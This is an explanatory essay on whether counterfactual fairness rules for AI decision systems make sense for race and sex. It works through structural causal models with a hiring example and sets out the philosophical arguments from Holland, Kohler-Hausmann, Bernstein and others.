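# Whether counterfactual rules about what may influence an AI decision are coherent

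## What it means to forbid an influence on a decision

A counterfactual rule for an AI system requires that the system would have given the same output if some fact about the case had been different. Lenders, employers and courts use software to score people, and a common way to forbid discrimination by that software is to require that an applicant would have received the same score if their race had been different. Race is then a *forbidden influence*, a feature that must not affect the decision. Critics object that for race, sex and other social categories, "if it had been different" has no clear meaning, because such a category consists partly of the traits that the comparison would hold fixed. Others accept some of this criticism and try to repair the rule.

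A US credit regulation words the prohibition in two ways. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) states that a creditor "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any aspect of a credit transaction. The current online edition, eCFR, states that the regulation's purpose is to make credit available to all creditworthy applicants "without regard to race" and several other traits. Neither phrase by itself settles whether a lender can comply by keeping race out of the software's inputs or must ensure that race makes no difference to its output.

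### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the race column from the data, an approach researchers call *fairness through unawareness*, fails to keep race out of a decision when other inputs carry the same information. In lending, these can include ZIP codes, surnames and occupations, according to Sharma (2026) in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds the name on a résumé and combinations of features, such as a person's browsing history. Checking each input for its overall correlation with race will not catch every such proxy. Sharma describes a variable that equals 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some of its members. If only a few members have a 1, the variable is weakly correlated with membership, but anyone with a 1 certainly belongs to the group, and a flexible model can learn to treat those people differently.

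Deleting race from a model's inputs can even make its predictions depend on race when they otherwise would not. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) show this in *Counterfactual Fairness* with a car insurer that predicts accidents. Aggressive driving, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also makes people more likely to buy red cars. Members of one race are also more likely to buy red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version, X = αA + βU and Y = γU, where A is race, U is aggressiveness, X is the car and Y is accidents. If the insurer fits its prediction to the car alone, the prediction is a multiple of X, which varies with race because it includes αA. If the insurer fits to both car and race, the coefficients are γ/β on the car and −αγ/β on race. Substituting αA + βU for X then cancels the race terms and leaves γU, which depends only on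 aggressiveness.

The cancellation depends on the causal structure. In their second example, a city predicts arrests from neighborhood and race, and heavier policing in some neighborhoods itself produces arrests. In this case, including race in the regression does not remove the effect of race.

Kusner and colleagues also tried deletion on survey data covering 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grade averages, leaving out race and sex. They then fitted a causal model in which race, sex and a hidden variable, "knowledge", affect the scores, and used it to generate the scores each student would have had with a different race or sex. The predictions shifted when race changed, though less than those of a model that had race as an input. They hardly shifted when sex changed, because the fitted link between sex and the scores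 was very weak. These results show how much influence remains after deletion only if the causal model is correct.

### Computing what would have happened

We need to know what causes the other inputs to work out how a change of race would affect them. Kusner and colleagues use a *structural causal model*, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It consists of observable variables, background factors that none of the observable variables cause, and a set of equations, one for each observable variable, that specify how its causes and the background factors determine its value.

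The running example is an invented case in which an employer's software scores job applicants and shortlists those with 60 points or more. A is an applicant's social category, either 0 or 1. E is the applicant's years of experience, S is the score, and U is everything other than A that affects E.

E = 6 − 2A + U

S = 10E − 5A

Belonging to category 1 leaves a person with two fewer years of experience, perhaps because earlier employers turned away people in that category. The software then subtracts another five points for the category itself. Experience here is a *mediator*, a variable through which one variable affects another.

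An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would ordinarily determine it, and leaves the model's other equations unchanged. Setting A to 0 is written do(A=0). Intervening assumes modularity, meaning that one part of the model can change without the rest. Critics dispute this assumption for social categories. Setting A to 0 for a person keeps that person's background, so it differs from looking up other people who have A = 0, who have backgrounds of their own.

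An applicant with A = 1 and five years of experience scores 10 × 5 − 5 = 45 and misses the shortlist. Working out how the applicant would have fared with A = 0 takes three steps.

1. Infer the background factors from what is known about the person (Pearl's term is *abduction*). From 5 = 6 − 2 + U it follows that U = 1.
2. Change the variable (*action*): replace A = 1 with A = 0.
3. Recompute everything downstream (*prediction*). Experience becomes 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 years, and the score 10 × 7 − 0 = 70.

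With a score of 70, the applicant makes the shortlist. Changing the category changes the decision, so the software breaks the rule. Of the 25 missing points, 20 come from the category's effect on experience and five come directly from the category. The decision would change in the same way for every applicant in category 1 whose U is at least 0 and below 2.5.

The example also shows what deletion achieves, and what would work instead if the equations are right.

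| Score | Applicant as they are (A = 1, E = 5) | Same applicant with A = 0 (E = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 10E − 5A | 45 | 70 |
| Category deleted: 10E | 50 | 70 |
| Category used to correct experience: 10E + 20A | 70 | 70 |

Deleting the category removes the direct five-point penalty but does not change the decision. The corrected score obeys the rule because substituting for E reduces it to 60 + 10U, which does not contain A. It achieves this by using the category as an input, as the insurer's better regression did. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), a reply to misreadings of the 2017 paper, its co-author Silva stresses that using the forbidden category in the calculation is part of the method, and that the paper's definition was meant to make this clear.

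### The definition of counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turn the three steps into a general requirement. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for any person with features x and category a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every value a′ that A can take.

Ŷ is the system's output. The hat distinguishes it from Y, the real outcome the system is meant to predict, such as whether an applicant would do well in the job. A is the forbidden influence, a is this person's actual value, and a′ is an alternative value. X stands for the other observed features, x for this person's values of them, and U for the background factors. The subscript A←a′ means applying do(A=a′) and recomputing the output. The vertical bar means "given that". On both sides, it is followed by the person's actual record, including their actual category,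 which is the evidence for the first of the three steps.

The equation uses probabilities (P) because a record may not determine the background exactly. Two applicants with identical files may differ in ways the files omit, so in general the equation compares two distributions of outputs. In the hiring example, the record does determine the background, so the left side puts all its probability on a score of 45, the right side puts all its probability on 70, and the equality fails. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, which requires the equality for each particular value of U. To prove that its own method satisfies this version, the paper assumes that one can always recover U by running the equations backwards, as in the example.

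The comparison is tied to one person's background because simpler rules fail. One such rule would require only that the average output under do(A=0) equal the average under do(A=1). Kusner and colleagues reject it because a system could discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favor of the other half while the averages stayed equal. Another rule would compare applicants whose records are the same apart from A, but those applicants can have different backgrounds. An applicant in category 0 with five years of experience has U = −1, while an applicant in category 1 with five years has U = 1. Their experience matches only because being in category 1 reduced the second applicant's experience by two years.

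Paraphrases of the definition often blur what is held constant. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the imagined world as one in which only the protected attribute has changed, "everything else remaining equal". Read literally, that would keep the applicant's experience at five years and give a score of 50, so the applicant would fail with either category. Kusner and colleagues instead hold constant everything that does not causally depend on A. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows them. In its university example, if an applicant's sex had been different, the entrance-exam score might have been too, because the applicant would have met different educational barriers. Changing only the attribute is much easier because it needs no causal model, but *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that this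 would make counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from *individual fairness*, the older requirement that similar people receive similar outputs.

### Four complaints behind "ill-defined"

People who call a counterfactual about race or sex ill-defined may mean any of four things, and they often conflate them. They may mean that the supposed change is meaningless, or that it doesn't specify a single change. Only these two complaints concern coherence. They may also mean that nobody can compute the effect of the change from data, or that it is the wrong change to forbid.

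The most radical objection is that no such supposition can coherently be made. The online journal Phenomenal World (2019) summarizes an argument of this kind by the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. On this view, calling a decision "directly caused" by race is incoherent, because a causal diagram that shows race as a single item, separable from socioeconomic status or school performance, rests on an incorrect theory of what race is. If that is right, the seven years of experience in the hiring example do not describe anyone, even if the arithmetic is correct. Silva dismisses as a "zombie" the related argument that race cannot be a cause because it has many constitutive aspects.

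A supposition can also make sense and still cover several changes with different results. If the applicant's category had been different from birth, the applicant would have the two lost years of experience and score 70. If it had changed the day before the application, experience would stay at five years, the score would be 50, and the applicant would still miss the shortlist. "Had A been 0" fits both cases, so the rule gives opposite verdicts on the same decision. Kusner and colleagues partly acknowledge this difficulty by treating an intervention on race as shorthand for a conjunction of more specific interventions, each of which may be possible, though not all together. The shorthand is harmless if everyone would expand it in the same way, or if every expansion would have the same effect on the score. Otherwise the rule is incomplete until somebody specifies which change it means, and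 this can't be determined by collecting more data.

Even when the change is well defined, computing its effect is a separate problem, because nobody ever observes the same applicant in both categories. The example assumed that one number, U, governs a person's experience in either category. Suppose instead that there are two, U₀ for experience in category 0 and U₁ for experience in category 1, each with the same spread around zero. Records of real applicants show how each number varies, but not how the two are related within one person. If they are always equal, the applicant would have had seven years of experience and 70 points, as before. If they are unrelated, U₁ = 1 gives no information about U₀, so the applicant's score in category 0 would center on 60, with about an even chance of making the shortlist. The corrected score, 10E + 20A, passes the test in the first case and fails it in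 the second, although in both cases its distribution is the same for the two categories. This is Silva's argument applied to hiring. He adds that no experiment could tell two such models apart.

Uncertainty about which variables cause which adds to the difficulty. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible causal diagrams for ten variables at about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. In its example, an auditor checks a tax authority's fraud predictor on Bob, a local with an income of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If being local adds 0.2 to income, Bob would have had 0.7 as an immigrant, and the auditor has to check the predictor at that income. A different equation would give a different income to check. The paper proposes fitting many plausible diagrams and reporting how far the results spread. A little background knowledge can reduce that spread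 considerably. On simulated data, telling the algorithm only that the sensitive feature comes causally before the other two cut the average variance of one classifier's counterfactual scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006. Such knowledge does not help with the pairing of U₀ and U₁, which remains undetermined even when the diagram is certain.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) compute a range within which the effect must lie where the data do not determine a single number. A wide range may leave an auditor unable to say whether a system complies. But the rule still has a meaning, because the effect is a definite quantity even when the evidence is too limited to determine it exactly.

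The last complaint is that forbidding an influence can be wrong even when the change is definite and its effect is known. Kusner and colleagues discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower admission rate than men. In the version they analyze, this happened only because women applied to more competitive courses. Had an applicant's sex been different, her choice of course and her chances might have been different too, so the process would fail the plain test. They judge the disparity acceptable if the choice of course was the applicant's own, and sketch a variant of the test that forbids only some path-specific effects, the parts of a cause's effect that follow particular causal paths. Lenders make a similar judgment about credit scores. Sharma notes that these scores differ between demographic groups, but practitioners still accept them as inputs.

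Choosing what goes into A is a judgment of the same kind. The definition lets a system use causes of the forbidden feature, since changing an applicant's race does not change what caused it. A score based on the race of the applicant's mother would therefore satisfy the definition. Kusner and colleagues answer that anyone who finds this wrong should add the mother's race to A. Silva insists that the choice is a value judgment that should not be left to an automated procedure.

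Silva also raises a harder case, in which a loan applicant owns a business that faces prejudice from its customers because of the owner's ethnic background. A counterfactually fair prediction does not count that disadvantage against the owner, but the customers will still stay away, and an owner who gets the loan may struggle with the debt. He suggests that government or charity funds, or tax incentives for banks, could spread the cost of such failures.

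## The case for the plain counterfactual test

The plain counterfactual test is attractive mainly because it matches what people usually mean by discrimination. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, calls discrimination partly a causal concept. If an employer discriminated against someone because of her race, her race made a difference to how the employer treated her. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Bostock*, a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination at work. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the comparison as one in which a person's "race and only their race" had been different.

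*Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) describes an imaginary society with two racial groups, where one employer sets every wage. Members of one group earn 30% less than members of the other in equivalent jobs, although the two groups have the same degrees, experience, skills, preferences and willingness to work. The obvious explanation is that a worker in the lower-paid group earns less because of her race, combined with the employer's belief that her group's work is worth 30% less. It also seems right that she would have earned more if she had belonged to the other group. Someone who denies that race can be a cause needs another explanation, and usually appeals to the employer's perception of her race.

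### What group statistics leave open

In Marcellesi's society, the wage gap reveals the discrimination because nothing else differs between the groups. Real applicants differ in many ways, so the same gap can have different causes.

Suppose the hiring software from the running example has no direct penalty, so that S = 10E. Applicants in category 1 average four years of experience and applicants in category 0 average six, so their average scores are 40 and 60. In the original story, people in category 1 lost two years because earlier employers turned them away. A category 1 applicant would therefore have scored 20 points more in category 0, and the software fails the test.

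Suppose instead that everyone in category 1 grew up in a town with few jobs and everyone in category 0 grew up in a town with many. Growing up in the town with few jobs reduces anyone's experience by two years, whatever their category, and category has no effect on where people grow up. If a category 1 applicant had belonged to category 0, they would still have grown up in the same town and had the same score, so the software now passes the test. Yet the records of category, experience and score could be identical in the two cases, and any criterion computed from those records alone would then give the same result for both. Recording the towns would help if each town had people from both categories, but an analyst would still need to know that category doesn't affect where people grow up.

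Rho and colleagues separate such explanations in data on COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. They found that being African-American had a positive but *spurious* effect on the score, meaning that race and the score were associated through shared causes. Moving from young to old had a direct negative effect. Comparing average scores would show the two gaps but not how each arose.

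### Does the test reduce to demographic parity?

This advantage would disappear if the counterfactual test were equivalent to a statistical criterion. Rosenblatt and Witter argued in a 2023 conference paper that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to *demographic parity*, the requirement that outputs have the same distribution in every group. For a hiring system, that would mean shortlisting the same share of each group.

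Silva replies that counterfactual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the prediction depends solely on background factors that are statistically independent of the category. The story of the two towns doesn't meet this condition. In that story, the score 10E passes the counterfactual test, but the group averages are still 40 and 60.

Parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness either. The corrected hiring score, 10E + 20A, has the same distribution in both categories, but it passes the counterfactual test only if each person's background would be the same in both categories (U₀ = U₁).

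In their proof, Rosenblatt and Witter construct a number from a predictor's output and then treat it as the person's actual background. Silva calls this a reification error and admits to having made such errors too. Parity can imply counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions that specify how a person's outcomes in the two categories are related.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) proves a more limited equivalence. Under its assumptions, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity *within each level of a hidden variable*. In the paper's example, a student's ability and gender both affect coursework, and ability is independent of gender. A grade predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when its predictions have the same distribution for male and female students of equal ability.

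The proof assumes that one can recover ability exactly from coursework and gender. It also changes the counterfactual, keeping the student's ability but redrawing everything else that affected the coursework, such as stress or a distracting neighbor. This compares the student with a randomly chosen student of the same ability and the other gender, so it no longer matters how this particular student's luck would have carried over. The result is therefore compatible with Silva's, as Generali Lince and colleagues point out.

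Their equivalence leads to a practical correction. The correction ranks a student among others of the same gender and ability, finds the predicted grade at that rank for each gender, and takes a weighted average of those grades. The proven limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving the limit requires about eight times as much data.

The analyst still has to choose the hidden variable, and that choice depends on a causal claim. In the original hiring story, the score 10E satisfies parity within levels of experience, but category affects experience, so the score differs by 20 points between categories among applicants with the same background U. An analyst who took experience to be the hidden variable would pass software that should fail the test.

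### No causation without manipulation

The test therefore depends on causal claims about race and sex, and some statisticians deny that such claims make sense. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland defended the slogan "no causation without manipulation". In his view, a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. Coaching a student for an exam could be such a treatment. Holland classed race and sex as attributes, which are not causes. Marcellesi reconstructs the argument that he and others make about race roughly as follows:

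1. Race is a necessary property, so a person of one race could not have been of another.
2. No statement about what would have happened had the person been of another race can therefore be true, except trivially.
3. The effect of race on an individual is therefore undefined.
4. Every cause has a defined effect on individuals.
5. Race is therefore not a cause.

Marcellesi rejects the claim that every cause has a defined effect on individuals, using one of Holland's own examples. Holland held that performance in primary school cannot be a treatment in an experiment, yet it clearly affects which secondary school a student attends, for instance by determining which schools will admit the student. Marcellesi also rejects the claim that race is a necessary property. Holland supports that claim by arguing that no experiment could change a person's race, but a situation can be possible even if no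 experiment could bring it about. Marcellesi proposes the slogan "No causation without counterfactual states" instead.

Pearl goes further and separates causation from any particular way of changing the cause. His *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) answers the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman, who had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined because diet and exercise might reduce body mass index by the same amount and still affect mortality differently. Pearl replies that do(obesity=x) stands for a minimal hypothetical change, not for diet or exercise. The change sets obesity to x and alters nothing else except what responds to obesity. He notes that researchers already reason this way about smoking. Its effect on cancer is worth estimating even though no available law or educational program can stop people from smoking. On this account, sex is a cause because other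 variables, such as hormone levels and height, respond to it.

Others agree that the imagined change need not be feasible. In an earlier draft of *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (2021), Weinberger observes that an ethics board would never let researchers make people smoke, though everyone understands what the experiment would involve. The educational note *Types of causes* accepts that one would normally try to change sexism rather than sex, but still counts sex as a cause because some outcomes would have been different if a person's sex had been different.

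Glymour and Glymour joined this dispute in 2014 in reply to epidemiologists. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* calls the controversy "something of a storm in a teacup" for epidemiology. On its account, philosophers ask what it means to call something a cause, while epidemiologists want to know whether the data justify a specific estimate. It would be strange to deny that race and sex can be causes in the philosophers' sense. But a claim such as that a group of Caucasians would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease had they been Afro-Caribbean needs more care. The counterfactual test needs claims of this more demanding kind, because an auditor who knows only that race has effects does not know whether an applicant's score would have been 50 or 70.

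Pearl's reply also assumes that we can define a cause without describing how to change it. His example is air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or quantity, yet the pressure in a tire affects how bumpy the ride is. The example works because physicists can define pressure separately, as the rate at which the gas transfers momentum to a wall. Defenders of the test need a comparable account of race, and Pearl's argument does not supply one.

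The philosopher James Woodward helped develop the view that causal claims describe what would happen under interventions, whether or not anyone could carry them out. That view supports the reply to Holland, but in *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) is skeptical about applying it to race. He argues that causal claims about a property are often unclear when the property seems impossible to manipulate. Claims that race causes differences in income or education often rest on counterfactuals that nobody knows how to assess, and they can violate modularity. He would replace them with studies of the specific economic and social mechanisms that disadvantage racial groups. He still considers causal analysis central to addressing racial inequality.

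### An embryo experiment and an employer's decision

The reply to Holland requires a change that one can at least specify, and Marcellesi offers one. In his example, a person's race is a function of biological and environmental factors. Experimenters randomly assign both sets of factors to embryos 30 days after conception, using genetic engineering for the biological factors and swapping embryos between mothers for the environmental ones. The experiment would be immoral and is presumably beyond current technology, but it would break no law of nature. Marcellesi concedes that it would not change an embryo's race if race is defined by ancestry, because the embryo would keep its biological parents.

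Weinberger objects that this is the wrong change, even if it makes sense. A candidate who asks whether an employer discriminated against her last week isn't asking whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a person of another race. In that life, she might never have applied. Weinberger describes the experiment as a change to a fetus's genes, and his objection is even stronger against Marcellesi's full version, which also gives the child a different mother and environment. One could instead specify other changes, such as altering the candidate's appearance, and these may have different effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* likewise says that the problem with a similar claim, that being female causes discrimination in hiring, is that several manipulations are possible.

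This weakens the argument that the test captures the ordinary idea of discrimination. Software that scores applicants at 10E fails the test because of what earlier employers did, although it gives no weight to category itself. That result makes sense if the aim is to stop software from passing on disadvantages that other people caused. The test is less suitable for finding out whether this employer treated an applicant worse because of a trait.

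### Suppositions that could not have been true

Even if Holland were right that a person's race could not have been different, there could still be informative truths about what would have happened if it had been. In *Social Dependence*, Bernstein defends *countersocials*, her term for statements about what would have happened had some social fact been different. Some of these are also *counterpossibles*, meaning that they suppose a situation that could not have existed.

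Philosophers including David Lewis and Timothy Williamson hold that counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with impossible suppositions, are all vacuously true, whatever their conclusions. On this view, if an applicant's race could not have been different, "the score would have been the same" would be true of every system, and so would "the score would have been different". A fairness rule that relied on this test could not distinguish one system from another.

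Bernstein argues that ordinary judgments show these counterfactuals are not all vacuously true. In one example, the police have pulled over a Black driver. It seems true that they would not have done so had she not been Black, but false that the tulips near Lakeshore Drive would then have bloomed more quickly. If both statements were vacuously true, this difference would be an illusion. Bernstein takes such differences as evidence that social categories themselves, and not just people's perceptions of them, are causes. A Dalit woman in India who regrets her limited marriage prospects regrets having been born into her caste, which also explains why others perceive her as Dalit.

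Whether a supposition is impossible may also vary between people. Gender might be essential to one person and not to another, a pattern Bernstein calls *impossibility variance*. She therefore wants one method for evaluating both possible and impossible cases. We would look for the situations most similar to the actual one in the respects that matter, even if some are impossible. To judge whether Donald Trump would have lost the 2016 election as a woman, we change his gender and keep the opponent, the political situation and voters' attitudes to female candidates. That situation seems closer to reality than one in which Prince William won, even if the first is impossible and the second is not. We can then ask what would have happened without first settling whether gender is essential to a particular person.

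Bernstein's argument gives good grounds for rejecting the claim that an impossible supposition makes the test meaningless, but it gives an auditor much less help in applying the test. Bernstein does not offer a full theory of when such statements are true, and the contrast between the police stop and the tulips is extreme. She argues that when we ask whether commentators would have called Barack Obama "articulate" had he not been Black, imagining him with less melanin isn't enough. We also vary his name, his presentation and his political roots on the South Side of Chicago. An auditor would need to know which of an applicant's traits to vary in the same way, and by how much, before deciding whether the score would have crossed the threshold.

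### Putting bounds on the effect

Recent technical work has concentrated on cases where the causal diagram is uncertain. Rho and colleagues use an algorithm to find the diagrams compatible with the data, then discard any that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining diagram, they sample many causal models that fit the records and calculate the effect in each one. The pooled results give a range for the effect. As the number of records grows, this range approaches the tightest bounds the data allow. The method works for any categorical data and does not assume linear relationships.

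Such a range depends on which diagrams the analyst allows, so a narrow range can show that the permitted diagrams agree without showing that they are correct. Valério and colleagues demonstrate this with the simulated data for which a little background knowledge reduced the variance of one classifier's scores to 0.0006. When they prohibited any arrow from the sensitive feature to one of the other two variables, the variance fell further, to 0.0001. They also found that fewer of the people the classifier had rejected would have been accepted with the feature changed. The diagrams agreed more closely and made the classifier look fairer only because the researchers had ruled out one route by which the feature could have an effect.

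These methods address the complaint that nobody can use data to compute the effect of changing a person's category. They don't address the complaints that the change is meaningless, that it could refer to several different changes, or that it is the wrong one to forbid. Every diagram they use already contains a variable for race or sex that an intervention can set.

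## The case that counterfactuals about social categories are incoherent

Some critics deny that any variable in a causal diagram can stand for race or sex. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, separates this objection from Holland's. Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white makeup and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. She takes the sketch to show that people can get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, but she objects that makeup changes only the signs of race. She holds a *constructivist* theory, on which race is a system of social relations and meanings that grew out of slavery, colonization and segregation, and this system gives the signs their importance.

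Kohler-Hausmann compares searching for the effect of race alone to searching for the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay. A researcher would have to remove each country's history, institutions, language and culture to isolate "Germanness", and it is hard to see what would remain.

### The modularity argument

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct this objection at the causal diagrams that fairness researchers use. In steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

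1. The counterfactual test treats a person's category as one variable in a causal model, and treats features such as choice of course as separate variables that the category affects.
2. Results from such a model are reliable only if the model is modular, so that one can change a variable or mechanism and leave the others as they were.
3. If one thing is part of what makes another what it is, changing the first can change what the second is, so the two are not modular.
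4. Many features that the diagrams show as effects of race or sex are part of what makes race or sex what it is.
5. The diagrams are therefore not modular, and the counterfactuals that analysts compute from them do not describe what would happen to anyone.

The first two premises describe Pearl's method, and defenders of the method accept them. The dispute is about the third and fourth premises and how much follows from them.

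### Causes and constituents

The third premise relies on a distinction between causes and constituents. A cause comes before its effect and exists independently of it, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks a moment later. A *constitutive relation* holds at a single time, between a thing and whatever makes it that kind of thing. For example, two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom are a water molecule, not the cause of one.

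What causes something and what it consists of are easy to confuse because both can answer a "why" question. If someone asks why John is Catholic, one answer is that his parents raised him in the Church, which is a cause. Another is that he believes in the resurrection, accepts the Church's teaching on the Pope and goes to Mass, which is what his being Catholic consists of.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a researcher who wants to measure how being Catholic affects some outcome. The researcher draws a diagram with one box for "Catholic" and others for papal infallibility, the resurrection of Christ and Sunday Mass. The arrows could run from "Catholic" to the other boxes or the other way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think both versions are wrong, because it isn't clear what being Catholic means without these doctrines and practices, or what they mean without it. Suppose the researcher now replaces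 Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for all Catholics. If the diagram is modular, Catholicism keeps its meaning, its connection with the papacy and the sacraments, and all its other effects, which hardly anyone who knows the religion would predict.

Individual Catholics can depart from the pattern, as Clara does in the same example: she rejects Pope Francis and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. But the argument is about the category as a social fact, and the papacy is part of what Catholicism is, whatever Clara thinks of it. Comparing people like John with people like Clara therefore doesn't separate the effect of Catholicism from the effect of belief in papal infallibility. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim only that modularity fails if papal infallibility is a constituent of Catholicism, not that it is one.

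### Math at Berkeley

They then apply the distinction to the Berkeley admissions data. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programs and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, and sometimes women did slightly better. Pearl's diagram of the case has three variables. Sex (S) affects choice of department (D), and sex and department can both affect admission (A):

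D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

Two imaginary departments are enough to reproduce the overall figures. Math admits 50% of its applicants and history admits 25%, regardless of sex. If 76% of men and 40% of women apply to math, the rates are:

Men: 0.76 × 50% + 0.24 × 25% = 44%

Women: 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 25% = 35%

In this version sex has no *direct effect* on admission. If everyone has to apply to math, changing an applicant's sex leaves the chance of admission at 50%. The nine-point gap is entirely *indirect*, because it comes from the choice of department. Pearl treats the direct effect as the measure of intentional discrimination, so he would find none here.

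Modularity also allows an analyst to change f and leave g alone. If women chose departments as men do, 76% of them would apply to math, and the model predicts that 44% of women would get in. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this prediction assumes sex and math would otherwise stay the same. In the actual world, they write, math is "a male-y thing". More men apply, society encourages boys to see math careers as suitable for them, and people who judge applications associate math with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think such patterns help give sex its social meaning. If they are right, sex would mean something different in a world where women applied to math as often as men, and departments might not admit people by the same function g.

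### Earlobes and Royals

The fourth premise needs a reason to think that these patterns are part of sex and not merely results of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer one based on what people find objectionable about discrimination. An admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but this isn't the special kind of wrong that discrimination law addresses, because earlobes have no social significance. In an imaginary society that steers people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and toward the humanities, the same rejection would be discrimination, even though the bodily trait is the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a protected category must consist of more than a trait, and that the rest of it is the social arrangements that causal diagrams show as separate effects.

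Kohler-Hausmann reaches a similar conclusion by calling discrimination a *thick ethical concept*. The philosopher Bernard Williams used this term for concepts that both describe and evaluate an action, and Kohler-Hausmann's examples include chivalry and piety. She imagines an island where an upper class of Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist might establish that people would have stayed on the sidewalk if the approaching person had lacked a cape or stick. But she would also have to understand what a Royal is to know whether she had seen subordination or just a way of coping with narrow sidewalks.

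Both examples show that social context determines whether acting on a trait is a serious wrong, but they don't show that an auditor has to change the context along with the trait. The earlobe society could pass a law against counting attached earlobes against applicants. The society's treatment of people with attached earlobes would justify the law, but the law could still be about earlobes. An auditor could ask whether an applicant would have got in with different earlobes, without changing anything about the society.

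*Racial difference and difference-making* (Hu 2026) states the underlying tension without relying on a view of what makes discrimination wrong. Most scholars now think social differences define race. On the leading accounts of causation, a cause is something that makes a difference when other conditions are equal. But two people of different races who were equal in every other social respect would lack the differences that define their races. Causal research on race therefore seems to depend on those differences and also require removing them. Hu hopes to resolve the tension without giving up causal inquiry about race, a more conciliatory aim than that of the 2019 article, which calls the counterfactual model of discrimination "wrong".

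### Three theories of race

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue by elimination. Suppose a lender's software turns down Nora, who is Latina, and someone claims that it would have approved her if she had not been. To evaluate the claim, one needs a theory of what being Latina is, and Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three kinds:

- *Biological essentialism* treats race as a set of inherited features common to a group. An analyst can vary such features like any other physical attribute, but the theory is scientifically outdated, and colonial powers used it to justify conquest and slavery.
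- *Skepticism* denies that races exist, which leaves nothing to vary.
- *Constructionism* holds that historical events and political power created races, and that the concept is worth keeping as a means of fighting injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart suggest that race in this sense arguably can't be varied separately from that fight.

The counterfactual seems to require essentialism, the one theory its users would not want to hold. Kasirzadeh and Smart rightly put this tentatively, because their list of theories leaves gaps. A skeptic can deny that races exist and still accept that there are *racialized* groups, meaning people whom others sort and treat as if they belonged to races. The skeptic can then ask how a lender would have treated Nora if others had not racialized her as Latina. The case against constructionism is also weak. If constructionists keep the concept of race to fight injustice,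 checking a lender's software for discrimination looks like a proper use of it.

Kusner and colleagues suggested that an experimenter could vary the perception of race rather than race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant approach to defining the effect of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't agree on what they perceive as race, so the experimenter would first need a theory of race.

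They also make the common mistake of thinking that counterfactual fairness keeps everything else about the person the same. Later in the paper they consider the correct version, which keeps the same only what doesn't causally depend on race, and ask how anyone knows which things those are. This is a better objection, but it is about what we can know, not whether the counterfactual is coherent.

Kasirzadeh and Smart's remaining argument would apply to counterfactuals about anything. It concerns the method of looking for the situations most similar to the actual one, which Bernstein extends to impossible cases. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world in which the button failed would be much more similar to ours than a world after a holocaust. So whether the sentence is true depends on which similarities count. People use such sentences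 anyway, but auditors need to specify what they are holding fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend something similar. They give designers questions to answer before using counterfactuals about race, such as which theory of race the designers have adopted and what justifies their standard of similarity, but don't propose banning such counterfactuals.

### The critics' own counterfactual

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still use diagrams and counterfactuals, but of a different kind. A *constitutive diagram* would show the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a category, and its users would ask how the category's social meaning would change if some of these changed. In the Berkeley admissions case, they would ask what being a woman would come to mean if math were no longer associated with men, instead of the usual causal question of whether a woman would have had a better chance of admission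 as a man.

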